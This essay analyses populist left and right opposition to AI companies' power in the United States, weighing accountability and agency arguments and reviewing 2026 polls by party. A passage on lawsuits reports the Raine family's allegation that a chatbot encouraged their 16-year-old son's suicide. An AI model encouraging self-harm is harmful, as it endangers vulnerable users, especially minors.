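The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry's power, calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". One of its examples is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk led in 2025. DOGE officials used AI to look for savings and gained access to federal data that could be very valuable to Musk's companies. The institute concedes that it does not know exactly what they did with the data. An official who owned no AI company would have had less reason to misuse it.

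The left's most everyday example is the use of personal data to set prices and wages. A shop that knows where you live, what you have searched for and how often you buy nappies can estimate the most you would pay, and charge you that. A ride-hailing app can use a driver's history to estimate the lowest pay she would accept. The AI Now Institute argues that firms deepen inequality when they use such intimate information this way. The practice is also hard to police, because a customer who sees only her own price cannot tell that the next customer paid less.

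In 2024 Elizabeth Warren asked the supermarket chain Kroger whether it would use electronic shelf labels to vary prices this way, and Kroger denied that it would. In 2025 Casar and Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to stop companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages.

The right also talks about wealth. In OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), an interview on the eve of Trump's second inauguration, Bannon described two sets of oligarchs, one on Wall Street and one in Silicon Valley. But Hawley emphasizes control over what people see and say more than wealth. He called every major product of the past twenty years a one-way "power transfer", "from us to them". His examples were phones that addict children, platforms that record every click, and companies that decide "who can speak and who not".

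Hawley would give Americans property rights in their data and repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so that people could take the companies before a jury. "Let the people sue", he said. Sanders would put workers on the companies' boards. Hawley also wants the government to inspect frontier models and companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and Sanders could vote for either measure.

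Hawley was arguing with his own party as much as with Silicon Valley. On the day of his speech, Zuckerberg sat next to Trump at an event down the street, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Nine months later, Hawley told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of "the worker and the family and the small town", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

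Sanders and Bannon both favor a remedy in which the public takes a share of the companies. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), Sanders proposed a one-off 50% tax on AI labs, and Bannon wanted to go further. Owners can vote out executives, so public shares would address premise 2 directly. But a government that made money from AI companies would have a reason to regulate them leniently. Fortune also reported that Sam Altman had been privately pitching government ownership to officials since early 2025, so he presumably did not consider it much of a threat to OpenAI.

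### The agency argument

The agency argument starts from what AI does to people's lives:

1. AI is changing people's work, their children's upbringing, their beliefs and the places where they live.
2. People should decide on changes that go this deep into their own lives.
3. At present, company leaders make most of the decisions that bring these changes about.
4. Therefore, the people affected should make those decisions instead, through institutions they control.

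A country could satisfy the accountability argument without satisfying the agency argument. If a federal regulator could fine AI companies and dismiss their executives, the executives would have someone to answer to. But the regulator might still approve a companion chatbot for ten-year-olds over the objections of nearly every parent.

Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. Supermarkets and television also changed family and town life, and few people think the country should have voted on them first. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if everyone affected by a decision must have a say in it, almost everybody in the world would get a say in almost everything. So anyone who makes the agency argument has to explain how AI differs from these earlier technologies.

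Sanders's explanation is the speed and size of the change. In his February speech he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects AI to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two to get 100 times the impact, which is doubtful arithmetic. He wanted to halt new data centres "to give democracy a chance to catch up". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives what is probably a better reason, the risk of "societal lock-in", in which AI permanently narrows the choices open to later generations. For example, a town may not be able to revive a trade that nobody under fifty has learned.

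Sanders and Hawley both begin their arguments about work with the industry's own predictions. Sanders read out OpenAI's stated mission of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". Hawley cited a chief executive who thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone in five years, and he expected self-driving vehicles to put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once.

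When Sanders spoke, the measured effects were smaller than the predicted ones. He cited a Stanford study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. The agency argument does not depend on the predictions coming true, because an executive who sets out to replace most workers is trying to make a decision about other people's lives even if the attempt fails.

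Both senators say that work gives life meaning, but they draw different conclusions. Sanders wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, so he can accept a future with less work as long as workers share the gains. A generous universal income would therefore address much of his complaint, but very little of Hawley's, because Hawley wants to reserve most jobs for humans. He thinks only humans should drive, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment. He reasons that God gave Adam and Eve purposeful work, and that a man who cannot support a wife and children "is not free".

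The left and the right are closest on protecting children. Sanders cited a Common Sense Media poll in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship, and he asked whether anyone wanted to give "these very same companies" more power over children after twenty years of social media. Hawley wants enforceable technical standards against harmful interactions with minors, and perhaps age checks for chatbots. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counsellor, as saying it was important that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

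Goodin's problem of who should decide hardly arises here, because most people already agree that parents should. Parents have legal authority over their children, so a company that offers a child an AI companion without asking the parents is making a decision that belongs to them.

The right connects local life to its belief in state self-government. The Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose the moratorium. They argued that "those closest to a community are often best positioned to discern its needs". They also objected to a plan to withhold broadband money from states that kept regulating AI, calling it "coercion". The signers, not all of them conservatives, included an imam at Duke University, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

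The AI Now Institute also recommends local action, but it treats local government as a means to an end, whereas the faith leaders value it for its own sake. The institute argues that residents who live with a data centre's pollution, water use and electricity demand have a chance of stopping it, as local activists did for a time in Chile and the Netherlands. People who support local control for its usefulness may well abandon it when a friendlier government takes over in Washington.

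### The religious objection

The right says more about belief than about any other part of the agency argument. Hawley opened his 2025 speech with Gilgamesh, the king of Babylonian legend who finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent, and goes home mortal. He was criticizing transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. He traced the idea to the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and he drew attention to the words "a few of us".

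Hawley argues that only God is God and all humans are God's creatures, so no human being stands above the rest by nature. Therefore, he concludes, "we allow no man or class of men to rule over us". In his view, people who try to become more than human are claiming a higher rank, and with it a right to rule. This lets him treat the search for immortality and the power of technology firms as a single wrong.

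Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's "War Room", objects to building such machines at all. He told Woolf that it was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake, because developers first make an image of the human mind and then try to make something greater, "a de facto God". In his book *Dark Aeon*, which has a foreword by Bannon, Allen defined transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and wrote that billions of people had already begun this merger with their smartphones. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, puts the evangelical view more mildly, saying that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, so nothing should supersede them.

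Other Christians connect AI with idolatry. A writer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, cites Isaiah 44, in which a man burns half a log to cook his dinner and carves a god out of the rest. The writer borrows a related idea from Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic who thought that past a certain threshold people stop using a tool and start serving it.

Catholics can draw on more than a century of teaching about industry. Pope Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII led the Church during the Industrial Revolution. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII defended workers' associations, a living wage and private property, but rejected socialism, so Sanders and Hawley could each quote him with approval. Later popes added subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, which supports the case for leaving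 some AI policy to the states. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican warned against putting a human artefact in the place of God.

Many believers support much of AI's development and use. The evangelical and other Christian leaders who signed Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter to Trump, told him that America must win the AI race. But they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" and asked for an advisory council that included people of faith. Jeff Grenell, a signatory who trains other pastors, told Woolf that he lets them use AI to outline their work but not to write it, because the content has to come from their own minds and hearts.

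The charge of blasphemy fits badly with the agency argument, because if building a rival to God is wrong, public approval does not make it right. Yet Allen signed the Pro-Human declaration, which would permit superintelligence once there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe and "strong public buy-in". He may have signed because he expects neither condition to be met. Hawley's version is easier for outsiders to accept, since a secular socialist can agree that no class of people should rule over everyone else. Sanders even borrows the religious language, writing in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters' views on AI, robotics technology* that the billionaires who own the major AI companies must not "play God".

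Some conservatives think Hawley is wrong to treat transhumanism as the enemy. A writer in The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" that is more prominent in conservatives' minds than in reality. This is a fair criticism of what the speech says about motives, because a remark from 1957 is poor evidence of what today's executives want. It doesn't affect the accountability argument, which applies equally to executives who are not transhumanists.

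### Who "the people" are, and who should act for them

Both sides want to give power to the people, but they mean different people. Sanders usually means those who work for a living, as opposed to billionaires. Sometimes he means everyone, as when he said in September 2026 that "people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future. Hawley's "common man" is an American who works with his body, such as a farmer, an assembly-line worker or a builder "with his hard hat and hammer". Bannon wants to protect workers born in the United States, and opposes visas that let companies hire skilled foreigners. Sanders has attacked the same visas as a source of cheap labour, so he and Bannon differ less on this than they appear to. The AI Now Institute gives special attention to communities of colour, disabled people and rural residents.

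Sanders's broadest definition of "the people" would include a foreign engineer who thinks her American employer is being reckless, but Bannon's probably would not. A fifty-year-old truck driver fits any of the definitions, which may be why both Sanders's speech and Hawley's mention truck drivers.

Disagreement about institutions is harder to avoid, because some institution has to make the decisions. Sanders and Casar want Congress to create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier models, with a board of independent experts to advise it. Hawley relies on federal inspection, private lawsuits and the states, though he defends state power partly as a stopgap "while Congress gets its act together". The faith leaders of the Logos & Sofia coalition want a strong federal framework that leaves states free to lead.

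The agency argument cannot settle which of these is right because it does not specify which group should decide. If Texans want light rules for AI and Americans as a whole want strict ones, "let the people decide" could justify either set of rules.

By signing the declaration, Bannon agreed that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". Yet he would rather Trump act alone than wait for Congress. He could reply that Americans elected Trump, but that defense would also apply to Trump's decision to leave the companies largely alone.

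### Expertise and the race with China

The most common reply is that legislators do not understand AI well enough to govern it. Sanders's own remarks lend this some support. He told the Senate that he was not a computer scientist and had failed physics in college, and that Congress was "way, way behind". In the same speech he conflated the number of calculations needed to train a model with the amount of data. This error hardly matters in a speech but would matter a lot in a bill that applied only to models above a certain number of calculations.

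Critics answer that legislators can choose the aims and leave the technical work to specialists. The Trump allies who wrote to him in May 2026 compared AI to aviation and nuclear systems, which Congress regulates even though most members cannot fly an airliner or run a reactor. Sanders and Casar's bill would give the technical work to an expert board. Sanders adds that the people who build the models do not fully understand them either.

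In a transcript from his programme, published in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025), Bannon calls the industry's leaders "completely and totally incompetent" outside a very narrow area of technology. This is a silly thing to say about people who have built some of the world's most valuable companies, but it contains a sensible point, since people can know how to train a model without knowing how many call-centre jobs a town should give up for cheaper customer service.

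The reply is still persuasive when the question is technical. Many of the people who can test frontier models for dangerous abilities work for the companies that make them. An agency would have to hire them away, at some risk of cultural capture. The need to recruit them is a reason to pay government engineers well, but it does not show that the companies should write the rules.

A second worry is that regulation would slow American companies and help China. The prevailing view in the White House, Axios reported, was that light regulation would win America the race. Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

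Competition with China is a fairly weak objection to the accountability argument. It bears on how strict the rules should be, and Congress could write permissive rules if it thought speed was essential. The objection is stronger against the agency argument, because asking the public takes time and Sanders openly wants to slow development so that democracy can keep up.

Sanders replies that a race to eliminate millions of jobs, or to build an AI that destroys the planet, "is not a race anyone should win". He wants Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon said he admired what the Luddites had tried to do, and complained that Americans were hearing about China's position from the same oligarchs they had "turned everything over" to. According to Curi, Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology.

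People can reasonably discount a warning from someone who profits if the public believes it, but the warning may still be true. The two men's answers also conflict, because a treaty would need Beijing's cooperation, which would be harder to get while Washington was trying to "quarantine" Chinese AI.

### Elections and lawsuits as existing checks

Perhaps voters already have the control the critics ask for. They elected Trump, who has chosen to rely on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. On this view, the companies have authority because the public's representative gave it to them, and a later president or Congress can take it back.

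Sanders answers that nobody really chose. He says Congress has been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He is partly right, since voters pick a president on many issues at once, and AI was a minor one in 2024. But a legislator who opposes a bill because she thinks it would do harm has made a choice, even if it looks just like neglect from the outside. Elected officials also disagree. Congress twice declined in 2025 to block the state AI laws Trump wanted to override, so his preference cannot be taken as the whole public's.

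A better answer is that handing a task to a company is compatible with accountability as long as the public can see how the company performs and take the task away. Voters cannot judge a company that keeps its internal safety warnings secret, as OpenAI did. And officials who depend on a company's models for their daily work will find it hard to stop using them, even if voters want them to.

The reply still means that the critics can no longer call company authority undemocratic simply because companies hold it. They have to show that the public did not know what it was agreeing to or could not easily undo it. Bannon also has to explain why the president he supports agreed, and he mostly blames the president's advisers.

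Lawsuits are another existing check. Woolf describes the case of Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI for wrongful death. Their son Adam, aged 16, took his own life in April 2025, and his father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged him. If a jury can make OpenAI pay damages, people harmed by AI have a way to correct the company's decisions, and premise 2 of the accountability argument needs qualifying.

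Many critics accept this and want more of it. The declaration's signers would give victims longer to sue over harms that emerge slowly, and would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Sanders and Casar would punish violations of their proposed ban with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Even so, courts act after the harm is done, and a plaintiff must trace her injury to a particular defendant. The Raines have to prove that the chatbot caused their son's death. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software generally has no claim against the company that made it. A court also cannot collect more money than a company has, so the threat of damages is weak protection against a disaster that kills thousands.

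Liability law is also a set of public rules, and companies lobby over it. A firm that could write its own liability standard would have little to fear from a jury, so the objection to company authority applies to liability law too.

### Whether populists would weaken the overseers

Some sceptics worry less about the arguments than about the people making them. Oversight of AI needs agencies with expert staff, courts that the government obeys, and officials who can tell a president that he is wrong. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller argued in *What Is Populism?* (2016) that populists claim to be the only true representatives of the people, which gives them a reason to treat independent institutions as obstacles. Bannon promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC. If a movement that distrusts every expert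 and civil servant defeated the companies, it might have nobody left to inspect their models.

The AI Now Institute would answer that technology oligarchs are already doing this damage. It describes DOGE's work as an attempt to dismantle government services and centralise power in the name of efficiency. Müller's description does not fit the proposals of Sanders, Casar or Hawley well. Sanders and Casar propose to build an institution, and Hawley relies largely on courts and states, where a president cannot fire the judges or governors.

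It fits Bannon's better. If the most powerful models needed approval from officials the president could dismiss at will, the companies would answer mainly to the president, who could turn down a model because its maker had criticised him. Sanders and Casar's agency would share some of this weakness, since presidents can normally dismiss cabinet members and an advisory board can only advise. Court review like that in Anthropic's draft bill would offer some protection, but a judge who wanted more evidence could leave a dangerous model running in the meantime.

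## What voters in each party think of AI companies

Sanders, Hawley and Bannon all claim to speak for the public, and most of the public shares their distrust of AI company leaders. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans trusted those leaders not much (29%) or not at all (45%). Only 3% trusted them a lot.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The September result was also 74%, but for a different question. Straight Arrow News quoted the March result and Newsweek the September one, so a reader who saw both could easily take them for the same finding. Someone who distrusts AI executives might still oppose new regulation because she distrusts the government even more, and someone who wants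 regulation might think well of the executives, several of whom have asked for it.

### AI, the companies and the government

Most Americans in both parties think AI is moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% wanted it faster (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly".

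It is harder to say whether people like AI. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters, in which 56% viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports figures of 46% and 45% in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of this movement is probably sampling error, but people can also answer a general question about AI with a useful chatbot in mind one month and a rogue agent the next.

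*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February, found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of becoming more positive. Young adults had also become more sceptical about how businesses use AI, but this is weak evidence of their views on AI developers such as OpenAI, because the category includes any business using the technology, such as a bank with a chatbot.

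Sanders often cites the finding that only 5% of Americans think the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. The full result, from the March Quinnipiac University Poll, is less damning, because 47% said those leaders did not represent their interests and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Among Republicans, 56% said they didn't know enough. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most critical, with 64% feeling unrepresented, against 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, but this pattern should worry anyone in the industry who expects the public to come round once it understands the technology.

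The table gives the results by party. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Two rows come from the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues. Two more come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which University of Pennsylvania researchers surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

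| What respondents said | Poll (2026) | All | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 55% | 52% | 59% |
| I oppose new data centres in my area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 54% | 69% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 47% | 35% | 54% |
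| I am not confident that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 76% | 67% | 84% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 74% | 59% | 88% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 68% | 58% | 80% |
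| I am not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 67% | 61% | 74% |

The parties differ least on whether AI will do harm (a 7-point gap) and most on whether the government is doing enough (29 points). This is roughly what one would expect, since in 2026 a question about "the government" was partly about Trump. Even so, most Republicans thought the government under Trump was doing too little.

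### Who should write the rules

The objection to company authority is about who should write the rules for AI, and none of the questions in the table covers that. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries on that question in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent chose between imaginary proposals in nine pairs. The proposals were for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

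Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose it if government authorities, instead of technology firms, developed it. Both proposals in a pair happened to have the same aim about 43% of the time, so these figures understate respondents' preferences when the aims differed. With that corrected, respondents chose safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time and government over the companies only about 53%.

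American respondents preferred government to the companies, which is direct evidence that the public shares the objection. The preference looks mild compared with the wish for safety, though the American effect may be larger than the seven-country average, which includes Brazilians, who slightly preferred the companies. The public might therefore accept a rule written by an AI company if it looked protective. On workplace AI, where Sanders and Hawley press their case hardest, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and the companies.

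Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs preferred government to technology firms more strongly than everyone else did. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it gives little support to the populist idea that elites are happier than ordinary people to leave these companies in charge.

The researchers also asked how strongly people agreed that AI "requires regulation". Support was high everywhere, and higher among people who saw AI as risky or knew more about it. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference, and neither did ideology or trust in government. The researchers had predicted that left-leaning people would prefer government rules to company rules more than right-leaning people did, but they found no such difference.

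So distrust of the companies may not be why people want AI regulated. People can trust their airline and still want someone to inspect the planes. The result is limited, however, because the researchers measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not party loyalty. They also pooled seven countries, which could hide a link that exists only in the United States. The large American party gap in the table doesn't contradict this result, because a Democrat and a Republican can agree that AI needs regulating and still disagree about whether Trump has done enough of it.

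Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found in *Understanding support for AI regulation* that politics mattered. They analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables such as age, voting intention and fear of AI. The probability of each answer depends only on the variables whose arrows point to it. They used a computer to find the diagram that best fitted the answers, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows appeared consistently. They could then fix one answer, such as an intention to vote for the left, and see how the probabilities of the others changed.

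Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate and on which side they intended to vote for. Awareness of the law depended mainly on how interested people were in AI and whether they had looked for information. Views were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity.

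The German study cannot show that voting for a party changes anyone's mind about AI. The researchers did not let the computer draw arrows from attitudes to politics, so the diagram could not have shown people choosing a party because of its position on AI. The variables also did not include trust in technology firms or in government, so the study can't confirm or refute Lundgren and Tallberg's findings about trust. But the two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because voting intention captures loyalty to a party, and people can follow a party's line on AI even if their views on income equality would not predict it.

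### Cues from politicians

Voters with little time for a technical subject may adopt the view of a politician they like. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had backed both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some respondents that he supported the liberal version of a policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever version they were told he supported, and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow him.

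Republicans had not followed Trump very far on AI by September 2026, even though this kind of influence ought to work well on AI policy, which most people know little about. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans said they put safety first and 18% said innovation. Asked what Trump put first, 42% of them said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. At least 24% of Republicans therefore thought he put innovation first but did not do so themselves. Many of the others either did not know his position or assumed that he shared theirs.

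The poll doesn't show that Republicans would keep their views if Trump campaigned loudly for the companies. To find out, a researcher could repeat Barber and Pope's experiment with a real AI bill, telling some Republicans that Trump supported it, others that he opposed it and the rest nothing. Lundgren and Tallberg attached no party or politician to their proposals, so their results describe opinion before voters hear which side their party or its leaders have taken.

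### Explanations for the distrust

Another explanation is that people distrust the companies when the companies are close to the other party. Trump's return to office provides a rough test of this. In 2024, with Biden in the White House, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues. By February 2026, after the executives had courted Trump, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. These changes offset each other, so the national figure stayed at 59%. Axios (2026) reported a similar split over OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026.

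AI companies' closeness to the party in power explains the new gap between the parties fairly well, but not the distrust that voters in both parties share. Most Republicans still lacked confidence in the companies while Trump was praising them. The parties also did not differ in 2024, when one might have expected Republicans to be more suspicious. Perhaps few people thought of AI companies as close to Biden. Trump welcomed the executives and praised AI in the same months, so a Republican who warmed to OpenAI could have been responding to the companies' closeness to him or to his praise of AI.

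Critics on both sides say that Americans' experience with social media has made them wary of AI. Results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center fit this claim fairly well, although the center did not ask respondents whether social media was the reason for their views. In the summer of 2026, 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to harm children's safety online, and 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected it to harm privacy. Both are familiar complaints about social media, and the party gap on each was 9 points, compared with 21 on AI's effect on the environment.

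A comparison with 2019 suggests that social media cannot be the whole explanation. That year, when Facebook was already more than a decade old, 58% of voters said big government was the greater threat to the country's future, while 35% chose big technology companies. By 2026, 52% chose the technology companies and 47% the government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Something after 2019 must have changed voters' minds, possibly AI or later revelations about social media and teenagers.

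In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. This increase overlapped with the period in which overall confidence in the companies did not change, so job fears do not seem to turn directly into distrust. Only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, including 22% of blue-collar workers and 32% of white-collar workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night, but he is not typical of blue-collar workers.

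It isn't clear which party's voters worry more about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 26% of employed Republicans and 24% of employed Democrats were concerned. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of all adults that spring, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried that they might lose their job or hours to AI. The polls differ in who was asked and how the question was worded, and a national poll includes fairly few employed people from each party.

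Opinion changed most sharply on local data centres. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% overall, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of the respondents both times, and their answers shifted by a similar amount, so the rise was not due to a change in who took the survey. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell slightly.

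People can evidently turn against a data centre without changing their minds about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Distrust of the company was not an option. Local concerns probably account for much of the Republican shift on data centres, but these surveys can't show whether people who blame a data centre for their electricity bills also come to distrust AI executives such as Sam Altman.

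A pollster could separate these grievances only by asking the same people, more than once, about their trust in AI leaders, their electricity bills, their jobs and their children's phones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed its respondents but did not ask about AI leaders. The evidence so far supports closeness to Trump, or cues from him, as the cause of the widening party gap. It does not show what caused the distrust that Republicans and Democrats shared before he returned to office.

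### Why support for guardrails is not support for a law

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. This doesn't show a mandate for any particular policy, because people mean different things by "guardrails". Someone who wants labels on AI-generated videos and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could both sincerely say yes, as could Altman and Cruz.

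A more specific question in the same poll is better evidence. By 86% to 9%, Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Because the question included a possible drawback, people could not agree merely because they saw none. But it left out who would set the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act and of Anthropic's draft bill could therefore both cite the 86%, though they disagreed about whether evaluators should need a licence. The public also disagreed about how much to slow down. Offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

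Advocates often ask poll questions that are hard to say no to. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reported that 86% of likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The hard questions are who would control the switch and whether engineers can guarantee that it works. Gallup found majorities both for government regulation and for companies working together on shared rules, so supporters of a federal agency and supporters of self-regulation could each cite a majority.

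The parties sometimes disagree when pollsters ask about specific choices. Fox News (2026) reported in May that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought protecting the public interest should be the priority. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Sanders's plan for a pause negotiated with China would face the same division.

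Opinion Today (2026), in *July 21, 2026*, described University of Maryland surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where large majorities of both parties agreed on proposals for regulating AI. The Maryland researchers usually brief people and show them arguments for and against a proposal before asking for their opinion, so vague wording is unlikely to explain the agreement. These surveys are the best reason to think that voters could agree on the contents of a law. But they don't show which proposals voters would give up to get others, and legislators have to make those trades.

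Opposition to preemption is easier to interpret because the question is simpler. In a 2025 poll cited by Public Citizen, voters opposed using the annual defence bill to block state AI laws by 57% to 19%. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with about a third undecided. In May 2025 the pollster Echelon Insights found that half of Republicans opposed the moratorium. Some advocacy polling is less useful. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told respondents that Republicans wanted the measure in the defence bill and Democrats opposed it, so respondents could answer out of party loyalty without considering AI.

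Voters who wanted to protect state laws did not necessarily want states to be in charge. In early 2026, 52% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% weren't sure. A person can want both federal leadership and state action until the federal government acts. Members of Congress could therefore vote against the moratorium with most voters behind them, but a vote for any particular federal system would have less certain support.

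Politicians also can learn little from large majorities about what voters will punish. About eight in ten adults in the October AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but the question didn't make them choose between issues, so they could call any number of things very important. When the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked people to pick the single issue that mattered most to them, fewer than one in ten chose even health care. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but a voter with that preference could still vote for the other candidate because of petrol prices.

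*Trump and AI* provides stronger evidence that many voters pay little attention to AI policy. Nearly every Republican had an opinion on how Trump was doing his job as president, but 42% weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy. A Republican senator who votes with Trump on AI can reasonably expect many of his voters not to notice. Voters also didn't clearly favor either party on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle it better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

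Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) found that in December 2025, 55% of registered voters trusted the Trump administration not a lot or not at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Democrats face the greatest conflict between wanting regulation and distrusting the government to carry it out. In early 2026, 88% of them thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% lacked confidence in it to do so effectively. These two figures come from different surveys, but if both are about right, at least 62% of Democrats held both views.

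Gottfried and colleagues found that the positions were reversed in 2024, when 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. A federal power to block AI models would outlast the president who first used it. Many Democrats would hesitate to give that power to Trump's officials, and many Republicans would hesitate once they imagined a Democrat holding it.

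## How groups on the left and right organise together

Most voters who distrust AI executives leave the lobbying to organisations, whose leaders often agree on little else. In late January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans. They included conservative academics, union representatives, Trump supporters and progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reproduces the start of a report in The Verge.

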